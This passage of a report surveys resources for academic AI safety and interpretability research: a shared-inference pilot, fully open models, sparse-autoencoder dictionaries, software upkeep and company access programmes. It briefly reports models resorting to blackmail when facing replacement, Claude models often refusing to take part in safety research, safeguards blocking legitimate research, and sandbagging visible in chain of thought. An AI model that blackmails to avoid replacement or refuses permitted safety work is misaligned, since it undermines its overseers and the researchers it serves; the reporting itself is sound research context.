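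The server had eight RTX A6000 GPUs with 48 GB each. The team advertised by email and on Discord, and 29 researchers applied. It chose 16 who were working on interpretability and had experiments that would fit on the server. They came from the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Austria and France. The team gave them tutorials, one on gender bias in a model's answers and another on neurons related to protective instincts.

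Participants used the service for many of the field's standard methods. Two of the most popular were activation patching and the "logit lens", which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. Activity was light in mid-May and peaked in the final week, with more than 700 requests on the busiest day. The server handled most of them successfully.

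Participants rated the system 4.2 out of 5 on average for how easy it was to learn and use, and 4.0 for how intuitive it was. About half estimated that it had saved them 10–30% of their time, a third estimated 30–50%, and one participant estimated more than 50%. All participants wanted to keep using it.

### Where the pilot ran into trouble

Some pilot participants waited up to 30 minutes to download activations. If a user saves the main output of all 32 layers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produces about 0.26 MB of activations per token. A thousand texts of 400 tokens each would produce roughly 105 GB, which would take about 29 minutes to download at the 60 MB per second of the Petals test. Users can avoid much of this downloading by doing more of the analysis on the server, but participants found that the server lacked some tools they needed. They asked for compressed results and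 for a way to run several steps of analysis as one task.

The service also occasionally froze or interrupted experiments, especially under heavy load. Some crashes happened when an experiment tried to read the weights of a model spread over several GPUs. Participants wanted the system to reconnect and retry automatically.

Much of the GPU memory was idle because two models could not share a GPU:

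| Model | GPUs | Memory available | Memory for the weights at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1 | 48 GB | 0.25 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2 | 96 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 5 | 240 GB | 141 GB |

The three models' weights filled only about 41% of the server's 384 GB of GPU memory. Experiments need some of the rest for activations, but GPT-2 small did not need a 48 GB card to itself. Participants asked for a Qwen or Gemma model, but the three models already took up all eight GPUs, so adding another would have meant removing one of them. The team also had to work out by trial and error how many GPUs to give each model.

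Heithoff and colleagues also tried to run the system on a conventional supercomputer at Friedrich-Alexander University in Erlangen and Nuremberg. It had eight AMD GPUs with 192 GB each, four times the memory of the Ansbach server. Switching from Nvidia to AMD was fairly easy because PyTorch hides most of the differences. The supercomputer's rules caused more trouble. NDIF's software comes in Docker containers, which need administrator rights that users of a shared machine don't have, so the team had to rebuild parts of it for Apptainer, another container system. The supercomputer also ended every job after a fixed time, but a shared model has to stay loaded so that people can use it at any time. The team got the core of the service working but did not attempt a full deployment.

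Anyone who hopes to turn a national computing grant into a shared inference service needs more than GPU hours. The computing centre must also agree to run the service permanently on some of its machines, outside the normal queue.

### What six weeks can show

The pilot is good evidence that a small university can install NDIF's software, keep it running for six weeks on modest hardware and support users in seven countries. It also produced a useful list of faults, such as slow downloads and idle memory, which are real with or without a comparison group.

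The evidence that the service speeds up research is much weaker. The time savings are participants' own estimates, and nobody measured how long the same work took without eDIF. The participants were also volunteers, and the team selected those whose projects suited the server. The team could have tested the effect better by admitting a random half of the suitable applicants in May and the rest in July, then comparing what the two groups had done by the end of June.

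Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that the survey response was low, and their percentages suggest that only six people answered. The reported split in time savings exactly matches three, two and one out of six, and the 83.3% who had partly integrated the system into their research would be five out of six. Both average ratings are also possible with six answers. If only six people answered, one unhappy user could have moved the ratings noticeably, and the ten participants who did not respond may have been less enthusiastic.

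The rise in activity is hard to interpret as well. Heithoff and colleagues attribute it to growing familiarity with the platform, but people may also have hurried to finish their experiments before the pilot ended.

The six-week pilot also cannot show whether European researchers would fully use a service built for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter model, and used the 70-billion-parameter one only occasionally. GPT-2 small runs on a laptop, and the 8-billion-parameter model fits on a single good GPU, though some participants may have lacked such a GPU or used the small models to test their code first.

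After the pilot, the participating institutions agreed to keep the Ansbach server running for selected pilot users. The team was negotiating with Heilbronn University for access to a cluster of H200 GPUs, had applied for a grant to build tools that need little or no coding, and had opened a website with documentation. It still had to add user roles and per-user limits on server use, which a service open to researchers across Europe would need.

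## Who supplies open models, stored activations and shared software?

Companies publish the weights of the strongest open models. Non-profits and universities publish most of the models that also come with their training data and code. Two of these projects have public funding, one until 2028 and the other until 2030. Activations from large models take up so much space that developers usually publish trained tools for interpreting them instead. Small academic teams write much of the software that researchers use with these models, often without long-term funding to maintain it.

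### What finished weights leave out

Researchers need more than a model's finished weights to learn where its behaviour came from. If a model flatters its users, a group with only the weights can look for activations that accompany flattery and try to suppress them. But the group needs the training data to find out which examples led the model to flatter, and checkpoints saved during training to find out when the flattery began.

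Heineman (2026), of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), counts a model as "fully open" if its developer releases the weights, intermediate checkpoints, all the data, detailed recipes, documentation and the code to reproduce it. Other definitions require less. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, note that the Open Source Initiative accepts a sufficiently detailed description of the training data in place of the data. With only a description, a researcher cannot remove a document from the training data and retrain the model.

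Several groups have used the data behind OLMo, Ai2's main family of language models. Ai2 reports that Goodfire, an interpretability company, traced a decline in safety to individual preference examples, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) describes how a team led by Yuan He at Oxford studied statements such as "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona". Models often preferred one order of the names, and the preference matched their training data. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to trace social reasoning with influence functions, which estimate how much each training document affected a particular answer.

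Ai2 has an interest in publicising these successes. Tracing can fail even when all the data is available. Other researchers removed the fine-tuning examples that seemed most responsible for a broad behaviour and retrained an OLMo model, but this often worked less well than removing examples at random. Open data made it possible to discover this failure.

Researchers who have a model's training code and checkpoints can also repeat part of its training with one thing changed. Szablewski and colleagues did this by inserting quirks into a late stage of OLMo's training. A group studying flattery could resume training from a checkpoint saved just before the behaviour appeared, leave out the suspect examples and see whether the model still learned to flatter.

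### The fully open projects and who pays for them

In 2023, EleutherAI, a grassroots research group, released Pythia, a set of models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The group trained them on the same data in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each. Researchers could therefore compare sizes and stages of training without wondering whether different data explained the result. Pythia's age now limits it. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the largest Pythia model scores around chance on MMLU and can handle only 2,048 tokens at a time.

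Ai2 released Olmicro on November 30, 2026, as a modern counterpart. It has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 checkpoints in all. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, or 192 GPU hours. That is fewer GPU hours than the model-organism study used, though on faster chips. A university group could repeat that run several times with different data. Pretraining the largest model takes a week on 128 GPUs, or about 21,500 GPU hours, which is more than the UK's Gateway route allows.

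Olmicro may also help groups predict results for models they cannot afford to train. On a set of standard tests, a trend line through the four smaller models' scores came within 0.3 points of the largest model's score. Those tests measure abilities such as mathematics and reading, and nobody has shown that deception or flattery follows an equally smooth trend.

In November 2025, Ai2's *Olmo 3* announced a family of larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, along with the data and intermediate results from each stage of training. An even larger generation is coming. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes training software designed for models approaching a trillion parameters.

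NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million to Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI), the project that supports OLMo. According to NSF's award record, *Research Infrastructure*, the agreement runs from August 2025 to July 2030, and NSF had formally committed $18.1 million by June 2026. The rest of NSF's share presumably depends on later budgets. NSF says the project is meant to speed up research in fields such as materials science and biology, so alignment researchers benefit from its openness but are not the main intended users.

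The money has bought a cluster of B300 GPUs, which came online in May 2026. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort, with the rest going to the final model. Publishing the exploratory runs means other groups don't have to repeat them, and failed runs may interest alignment researchers more than the finished model does.

A five-year award doesn't guarantee that a team will stay together. In March 2026 GeekWire reported that Microsoft was hiring Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led OLMo and was one of OMAI's lead investigators. Ai2's main philanthropic funder was also moving from general annual support to funding individual proposals, and people familiar with the plans expected the funder to favour applied AI over building open models. The funder said its strategy was still under development. Ai2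 has released new models and software since then, but OLMo now depends more heavily on the NSF and Nvidia money.

Switzerland has relied more on public funding for Apertus, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. The team trained the first version's models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on Alps, a publicly funded supercomputer in Lugano. The ETH Board, which oversees Switzerland's federal technical universities, is funding the wider Swiss AI Initiative from 2025 to 2028. France had earlier given the BLOOM project subsidised time on its Jean Zay supercomputer. According to Linåker and colleagues, BLOOM had more than 1,000 contributors from 66 countries.

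Marin, a project that researchers at Stanford University started in 2025, makes model training public as it happens. Participants propose and review experiments on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so outsiders can see an idea before anyone knows whether it will work. Google supplies much of the computing through a programme that gives researchers free use of its AI processors.

| Project | Model sizes | Main support | Duration |
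|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | EleutherAI, with computing from the company Stability AI | Training finished in 2023 |
| OLMo, including Olmicro | 275 million to 32 billion | NSF, Nvidia and Ai2's own donors | OMAI runs to July 2030 |
| Apertus | 8 billion and 70 billion | Swiss public funds and computers | ETH Board funding covers 2025 to 2028 |
| Marin | 8 billion and 32 billion | Stanford researchers, with Google's processors | Depends on Google's continued support |

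### Why few projects share stored activations

A group that cannot run a large model could in principle download activations that someone else has recorded. The size of such a collection is easy to calculate:

Size in bytes = tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

A model's width is how many numbers it passes from one layer to the next for each token. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, so at two bytes per number, storing these numbers for one token takes 32,768 bytes per layer. Storing them for a billion tokens, a modest amount for training an interpretability tool, would take 33 TB for one layer and 4.1 petabytes for all 126.

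The table compares these collections with two alternatives. Download times assume the Petals test's speed of 60 MB per second. The dictionary is a trained interpretability tool with 131,072 features, a size chosen as an example.

| What the group downloads | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a billion tokens | About 4 GB | About 1 minute |
| Activations at one layer | 33 TB | 6 days |
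| Activations at all 126 layers | 4.1 petabytes | 2.2 years |
| Dictionary for one layer | 8.6 GB | 2.4 minutes |
| Dictionaries for all 126 layers | 1.1 TB | 5 hours |

Storing activations is also poor value for anyone who can run the model. At $20 per terabyte per month, a plausible price for cloud storage, the full collection would cost about $83,000 a month. Processing the billion tokens again would take about 570 GPU hours on H100s running at 40% of peak speed, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 per GPU hour. Storage would be cheaper only if the owner reread the whole collection more than about 50 times a month.

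Stored activations make more sense in small, carefully chosen sets. Activations from one layer of the 405-billion-parameter model for a thousand conversations of 400 tokens each would take up 13 GB. A student could download them in four minutes and use them to train a probe for lying. The student would still need access to the model itself to run interventions, perhaps through NDIF.

### What a dictionary of features contains

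A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that breaks activations down into features, each of which ideally corresponds to something a person can recognise, such as California or broken computer code. It takes the activations x for one token and calculates

f = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here f lists how strongly each feature is present, and x̂ approximates the original activations x using those features. W, b, D and c are learned numbers, and σ sets weak features to zero. Training penalises both the difference between x and x̂ and the number of active features. Each column of D is the direction that one feature adds to the activations, so D works as a dictionary.

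The dictionary's size does not depend on the number of training tokens. With 131,072 features and a model of width 16,384, W and D each contain 2.1 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, they take up 8.6 GB together, about 1/3,800 of the space needed to store a billion tokens' activations from the same layer.

The drawback is that x̂ never matches x exactly, and the missing part might be what a researcher needs. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that simple probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than sparse autoencoders did. The team said it would give sparse autoencoder research lower priority. A university group that relies on published dictionaries therefore depends on the developer's choice of methods as well as models.

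### Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia

Google DeepMind publishes Gemma Scope, the best-known collection of such dictionaries. The first version, released in 2024, contains more than 400 sparse autoencoders and over 30 million features. It covers every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and some layers of the 27-billion-parameter model. The team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to produce it. Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 for the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. It required about 110 petabytes of stored data, and its tools have more than a trillion parameters in total. Anyone can download both versions, which few universities could have produced themselves.

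In *MURANO*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) used a downloaded dictionary of features to steer Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model six sentences that mentioned California, ranked eight features by how active they were on that word, and picked one that also made the model more likely to write it. They then added the feature's direction to the activations at layer 20 while the model answered unrelated prompts. At moderate strength, two of the displayed answers contained broken or repeated fragments of words. At the highest strength, all four answers turned into repetitions of "California" or "Sacramento". The feature affected the text, but the experiment did not show that it could control the topic without damaging the answer.

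Neuronpedia, a website Johnny Lin launched in 2023, lets researchers examine model features without downloading them. It displays features from Gemma Scope and other collections, with the texts that activate them and suggested descriptions of what they mean. Visitors can search for a feature and turn it up or down to see how a model's answer changes. The site held more than four terabytes of data when the project published its source code in 2025. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked its documentation in August 2026 and found support for recording activations, steering, sparse autoencoders and probing, but none for activation patching. The site is probably best for finding a promising feature, which a researcher can then test with a library or through NDIF.

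Neuronpedia also hosts an interface for circuit tracing, in which researchers try to follow the steps a model takes to reach an answer. In May 2025 Anthropic released an open-source circuit tracer that members of its fellowship programme had developed with the Neuronpedia team. It replaces part of each layer with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts a component's output instead of rebuilding its input. The tool then estimates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, removes the weakest links and draws the rest as a graph. Researchers can change a feature to test whether the graph is right. A circuit tracer needs trained transcoders for every model it supports, so the first release worked with Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

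### How inconsistent code causes silent errors

Most open models reach researchers through Transformers, a software library from the company Hugging Face. Every model family in it has its own internal structure. In GPT-2, for example, the layers are under "transformer.h", while in Llama they are under "model.layers". Code that looks for the wrong name usually stops with an error, so researchers notice the mistake.

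Errors that don't stop the code are more dangerous. Dumas (2025), in *nnterp*, describes one caused by version 4.54 of Transformers. Qwen and Llama layers had previously returned a tuple, a list-like container, with the activations as its first item. In version 4.54, they returned the activations directly. Researchers' code often took item zero of the output, which had been the activations for every prompt but was now the activations for the first prompt only.

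Suppose a researcher runs 32 prompts with code that takes item zero of a layer's output and sets every activation at the last token to zero. Before the update, this changes all 32 prompts as intended. Afterward, the same code may set only one activation to zero at each token of the first prompt and leave the other 31 unchanged. The program finishes normally and the answers hardly change, so the researcher may conclude that the layer does not matter, even though the experiment never altered it properly.

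TransformerLens, an older solution, rebuilds each model in a standard form so that users get consistent names. However, someone has to add every new model family by hand, and the rebuilt model may differ slightly from the original. nnterp, which is built on NNsight, keeps the original model code and adds standard names, so users can access layer 5 with the same instruction in GPT-2, Llama or Gemma.

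When nnterp loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the right shape, that attention values add up to one, that interventions affect the result and that skipping a layer behaves as expected. These tests caught the Transformers change on the day of its release. Dumas says they are sanity checks and that subtle bugs could still get through. In 2025, nnterp's list of tested model classes included neither OLMo nor the class that Pythia uses, so groups working on these two of the main fully open families might have had to supply the names and run the tests themselves.

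### Reproducible pipelines, and who maintains them

Murano, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, goes a step further and connects whole experiments. A user lists steps such as recording activations, finding important components, changing them and measuring the effect. Each step declares what it needs, and Murano checks that those inputs exist before running it. In one example, a test of every attention head in GPT-2 took 17 statements of code with Murano and 35 with NNsight alone. (Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between words.)

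Bayat Makou and colleagues used Murano to repeat two earlier studies. The first was about how GPT-2 finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John hands a drink to someone, where the next word should be "Mary". They found the same three attention heads that the original study had identified as supplying the name, but a second group of heads influenced only two of the three in the way that study reported. Replacing the output of all three with its average slightly raised the model's preference for the right name, so this test did not show that the heads were necessary.

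The second study looked for a direction in Llama 2 13B's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Adding the direction to false statements closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, compared with 85% in the original study. But in a related test of probes, accuracy differed from the original by as much as 10.5 percentage points. Shared software can make an experiment easier to repeat, but it doesn't guarantee the same numbers, because results also depend on the exact examples and settings. The team did not test whether Murano saves researchers time or prevents mistakes.

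Murano depends on nnterp, which depends on NNsight, which works with models from Transformers. A change in Transformers can break the other three. Hugging Face has commercial reasons to maintain Transformers, and NDIF employs engineers to work on NNsight while its NSF award lasts. nnterp has one named author, with links to two French institutions and to MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. German federal, state and research-council grants supported Murano. One of them funds a research cluster for seven years from 2026, but does not commit anyone to maintaining Murano.

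When a grant ends, maintenance usually falls to whichever authors still have time, or to users who need a fix badly enough to write it. The open licences let anyone take over, but few doctoral students can build a career on fixing other people's software. A funder could help by paying one engineer to run the main libraries' tests against each new version of Transformers and publish the failures. This would cost less than owning one eight-GPU server in the base case, assuming the $100,000 a year that Snapp-Childs and colleagues give for an entry-level specialist.

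### Are open models good enough to study?

The best open models are close to the best closed ones in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open model with the first public closed model to reach its score on a combined index. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 368.

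The size of the gap depends on the date and the test. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag then grew by a day every day. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public tests, or the training data may have included some of the questions. If either is true, the private figure is the better guide to how an open model would handle new problems.

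For most interpretability research, a few months' delay matters little. Getting computing time can take as long, and academics have tended to study much weaker models than the best open ones available. Size is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take more than seven times the memory of Llama 3.1 405B's. It also lacks the full training record that OLMo offers. But Moonshot made it by training Kimi K3 further, and both sets of weights are public. Comparing them could show what the extra training changed inside the model, though not which examples caused the changes.

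The three-month figure covers only public models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. If a new kind of deception first appears in a model that a company uses only internally, outsiders may have to wait for the public release and then for an open model to catch up.

Two models with the same score may also have learned very different habits, because companies rarely publish the details of their later training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. That training might well reward flattery. An academic could imitate the method on an open model, but would need realistic feedback from many users to tell whether the imitation was any good.

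Companies also add safeguards to their models, such as hidden instructions, filters that block dangerous requests and misuse monitoring. Downloaded weights include none of these. A study that gets an open model to give harmful advice is therefore evidence about that model, but not about how often the same attack would get past a company's complete product. Open models are good enough for developing methods and for studying how training produces a behaviour, but claims about a particular closed system still need a test on that system.

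Some public institutions also face limits on Chinese models. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems the following month. The main concern was data reaching China. That does not happen when a university runs downloaded weights on its own machines, but a broadly worded ban may cover this use too. American research funding has not ruled out all use of these models, since NDIF has offered DeepSeek-R1 on an NSF-funded computer. A group that has to avoid Chinese models can use Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Raschka places it 177 days behind the closed frontier, 84 days further back than Kimi.

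## What do AI companies give outside researchers, and on what terms?

AI companies mostly help outside researchers by giving them free or discounted access to models that anyone can pay to use. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay for fellowships, and Anthropic has let three research groups study how people use its chatbot, Claude. A few safety organisations have tested unreleased models, or models with fewer safeguards. There is no documented case of a company letting academics read the activations of a closed frontier model or run their own interventions on them.

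### Free use of public models

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in credits for its API, which lets software send requests to a model. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the program is open only to people with a current post at a university or other research organisation, and to non-profits that do research. The company reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants wait another four to six weeks. The credits expire after a year, and researchers can't take them to another university.

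Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program gives researchers free API credits for safety and alignment work. The company receives thousands of applications each month and reviews them monthly, according to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* Neither company's programme includes unreleased models.

A thousand dollars does not go far in automated research. The sample NAIRR request that reviewers rated excellent asked for $16,000 to use an OpenAI model. Both companies have been more generous to researchers who use AI for science:

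| Programme | Who can apply | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Affiliated researchers and research non-profits | Up to $1,000 in API credits, valid for 12 months |
| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | Safety and alignment researchers | Free API credits |
| ChatGPT for Academic Researchers | Academic researchers | Free use of OpenAI's advanced models through 2027 |
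| Claude team plan for scientists | Lead researchers at academic or non-profit institutions, who can add their labs | A free standard subscription for a year, or a larger one for $15 a month |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Any researcher | Up to $50,000 in credits per project |

OpenAI plans to give 100,000 academics free access to ChatGPT, and each can invite four collaborators from the same institution, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) reports that the programme started with 10,000 users and is part of a $250 million initiative. Anthropic is starting with 10,000 subscriptions and intends to add more.

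An alignment group could use a subscription to write code or analyse results, but it would normally need API credits to send a model thousands of test prompts. It could also apply for Anthropic's $50,000 science credits, which are open to any researcher. But that programme supports people who use Claude to study other subjects, so a proposal to study Claude itself might not fit.

Researchers who use the public API are fairly free to publish. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes papers about the API and asks researchers to report any security problems they find, but it does not require them to get approval before publishing. But the usage rules still apply, so a researcher who tests how a model responds to dangerous requests may lose their account and have to appeal.

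OpenAI's list of suggested topics includes interpretability, with questions about how models work "mechanistically" and what concepts they use. But the credits give researchers black-box access, so they can only guess at the answers from what the model writes.

### Early versions and versions with fewer safeguards

Safety researchers often need a model to do things that its safeguards block. Researchers discussed this in mid-2026 in replies to *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post on the gap between what company staff and outsiders can use. One reported that cybersecurity safeguards had become a "huge issue" for work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm from a model that may be untrustworthy. Another said that Claude Fable regularly blocked strategy research that consisted of reviewing documents and thinking problems through.

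Life scientists have a clearer way around such blocks. OpenAI is building a scheme to give vetted institutions a less restricted service, according to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The scheme is open to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. Anthropic is setting up a similar scheme with the US government and has enrolled its first participants. Both companies also have schemes for cybersecurity work, but a participant in the forum discussion had seen no equivalent for research on AI itself.

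Safety organisations negotiate access individually. According to replies in the same discussion, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not have a version of Fable without its restrictions on AI research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, had said publicly that OpenAI gave it a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without such safeguards to test before release.

OpenAI has occasionally invited applications more widely, as in December 2024, when it asked safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models (OpenAI, 2025). It more regularly works with organisations it chooses as outside assessors. Some of them tested early versions of GPT-5, and those working on cybersecurity and biology could compare versions with and without safeguards. Several could also read the model's chain of thought (the text it generates while working out an answer), which can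 show that a model is deliberately underperforming on a test.

The contracts are stricter than the rules for the public API. Contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) let assessors use their work in academic papers only after OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. Confidential information includes anything an unreleased model produces. This applies to individual snapshots, so an assessor who tested an early snapshot that was never released could still need permission after the finished model came out. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor and says payment never depends on the results.

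Government testers have had some of the deepest access of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave completely unprotected models, "helpful-only" versions trained to answer any request, and internal documents about its safeguards to the American and British government institutes that test AI systems. The institutes could also see the scores from the classifiers that detect attempts to get past those safeguards, so they could tell how close each attack had come to succeeding. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind have also shared models with the British institute before release, according to CEPA, a policy research organisation.

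Some of this work reaches academics as published results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but the Opus 4.5 snapshot and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused to take part in safety research. A university group could reuse the methods on a public model, but without pre-release access it could not have run the original test. Even governments cannot count on that access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic reportedly left UK AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time when it tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

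### Fellowships

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to do safety research full-time for four months. Applicants do not need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. Anthropic originally planned for 10 to 15 fellows for six months each, but more than 200 have taken part since early 2025.

Fellows receive close supervision from Anthropic researchers and about $15,000 a month for computing. The advertisement for the mid-2026 cohorts also listed a stipend of $3,850 a week. Over four months, the stipend and computing money total roughly $125,000 per fellow, not counting supervisors' time. At $3 per GPU hour, the computing money would rent 20,000 GPU hours, twice what the UK's Gateway route allows.

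The fellowship does not usually provide deeper access to Claude. According to Anthropic, fellows "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open models and public APIs. That is enough for many kinds of study. In one project that needed only the models' outputs, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict between goals. The circuit tracer that other fellows built with Neuronpedia needed access to the models' internals, so it worked on open models.

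Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from the fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts later joined the company full-time. The figures in the earlier advertisement were higher, with over 80% of fellows producing papers and over 40% receiving job offers. The two sets are not directly comparable, because papers can be finished before they are published and not everyone accepts an offer. Recent fellows have also had less time to publish. The hiring rate suggests that the programme is partly a way to recruit staff. This helps the field if those hired would otherwise have left safety research, but it helps universities less if they would have stayed.

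OpenAI (2026) announced its own pilot Safety Fellowship, which runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 and provides a stipend, computing support and supervision. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research* reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing, the same amounts as Anthropic's fellowship. OpenAI states that fellows will not have access to its internal systems.

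Anthropic and OpenAI both expect fellows to produce something public, such as a paper, and OpenAI also accepts a benchmark or dataset. Anthropic's supervisors propose projects, and fellows choose among them and develop them. The main difficulty for university groups is that a fellowship supports one person for a few months. A doctoral student would normally have to take leave to accept one. Anthropic's fellows must also already have the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because the company doesn't sponsor visas for them.

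Other companies include safety in broader research programmes. Google and Google DeepMind place student researchers and fellows, some of whom work on safety, on their own teams for several months, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Microsoft and Meta support outside work through grants, academic partnerships and residencies. For interpretability research, Google DeepMind's most useful contribution is probably still Gemma and Gemma Scope, which researchers can use without applying.

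### Studying conversations without reading them

In 2026 Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups studied how its model behaves with real users, which researchers can't learn from credits or open weights. The groups were METR, Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab and Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab. Each analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May without seeing any of them. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

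The groups used Anthropic Insights, an internal tool formerly called Clio, which works as follows:

1. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, such as whether the assistant pushes back on the user.
2. Claude reads each conversation in the sample and answers the questions.
3. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. It sorts the answers to open-ended questions into clusters of similar ones, and Claude writes a description of each cluster.
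4. The tool drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
5. Anthropic staff check the remaining clusters and send the researchers the descriptions and counts.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the company picked groups it already knew and trusted, with expertise its own team lacked, rather than holding an open competition. The partnerships began in February 2026. Anthropic paid for the analysis, and its staff helped adapt each group's questions to the tool. After receiving the results, the groups had about 60 days to write up their initial findings.

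The contracts limited Anthropic's review to four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Otherwise the groups could publish whatever they found, including results inconvenient for the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the groups had described the tool's methods.

Before handing over the results, Anthropic also edited or removed clusters that described how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers each time and gave a reason. The edits affected less than 5% of the clusters and conversations in each study:

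| Group | Clusters edited or removed | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

These percentages cover only the open-ended clusters. Oxford's also leave out one question. Anthropic removed all of that question's results because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. The reason is sensible, but the removal shows that Anthropic can cut more than a few sentences on grounds of accuracy.

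### What the three groups found, and how far to trust it

The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed Claude tasks that would affect others or be hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. Oxford's early results link users' moods to Claude's behaviour. For example, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time than older ones.

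All these findings depend on Claude's reading of the conversations. For METR's study, Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. METR compared similar estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of software developers and found that the two were correlated. That makes the comparison between models more credible, but the estimated time savings could still be too large or too small.

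The outside groups also had trouble wording their questions. Anthropic's own staff refine theirs over several weeks, but each new set of results for an outside group would have needed another privacy review. The groups instead practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where they could check Claude's answers against the text. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's real traffic, so some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories in the actual study. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the real conversations.

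Anthropic's guidance to the groups lists several other weaknesses. Asked what went wrong in a conversation, Claude will find something, even if nothing did. The descriptions also tend to sound alarming, so a cluster of conversations in which Claude agreed with the user might get the label "uncritical sycophancy". In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations did not clearly match their cluster's description, but the check covered only questions about topics. Nobody had similarly validated the tool's judgments of users' feelings or Claude's behaviour, the judgments that Oxford's study and most alignment studies would need.

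An alignment group measuring how often Claude flatters people could reduce these problems by asking a multiple-choice question that includes "no flattery" as an answer, and by testing the question on public conversations that resemble Claude's real traffic more closely than WildChat does. The result would still miss a large part of Claude's use. The pilot covered only individual users on free and paid plans, not business or API customers, and METR's sample came only from people who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

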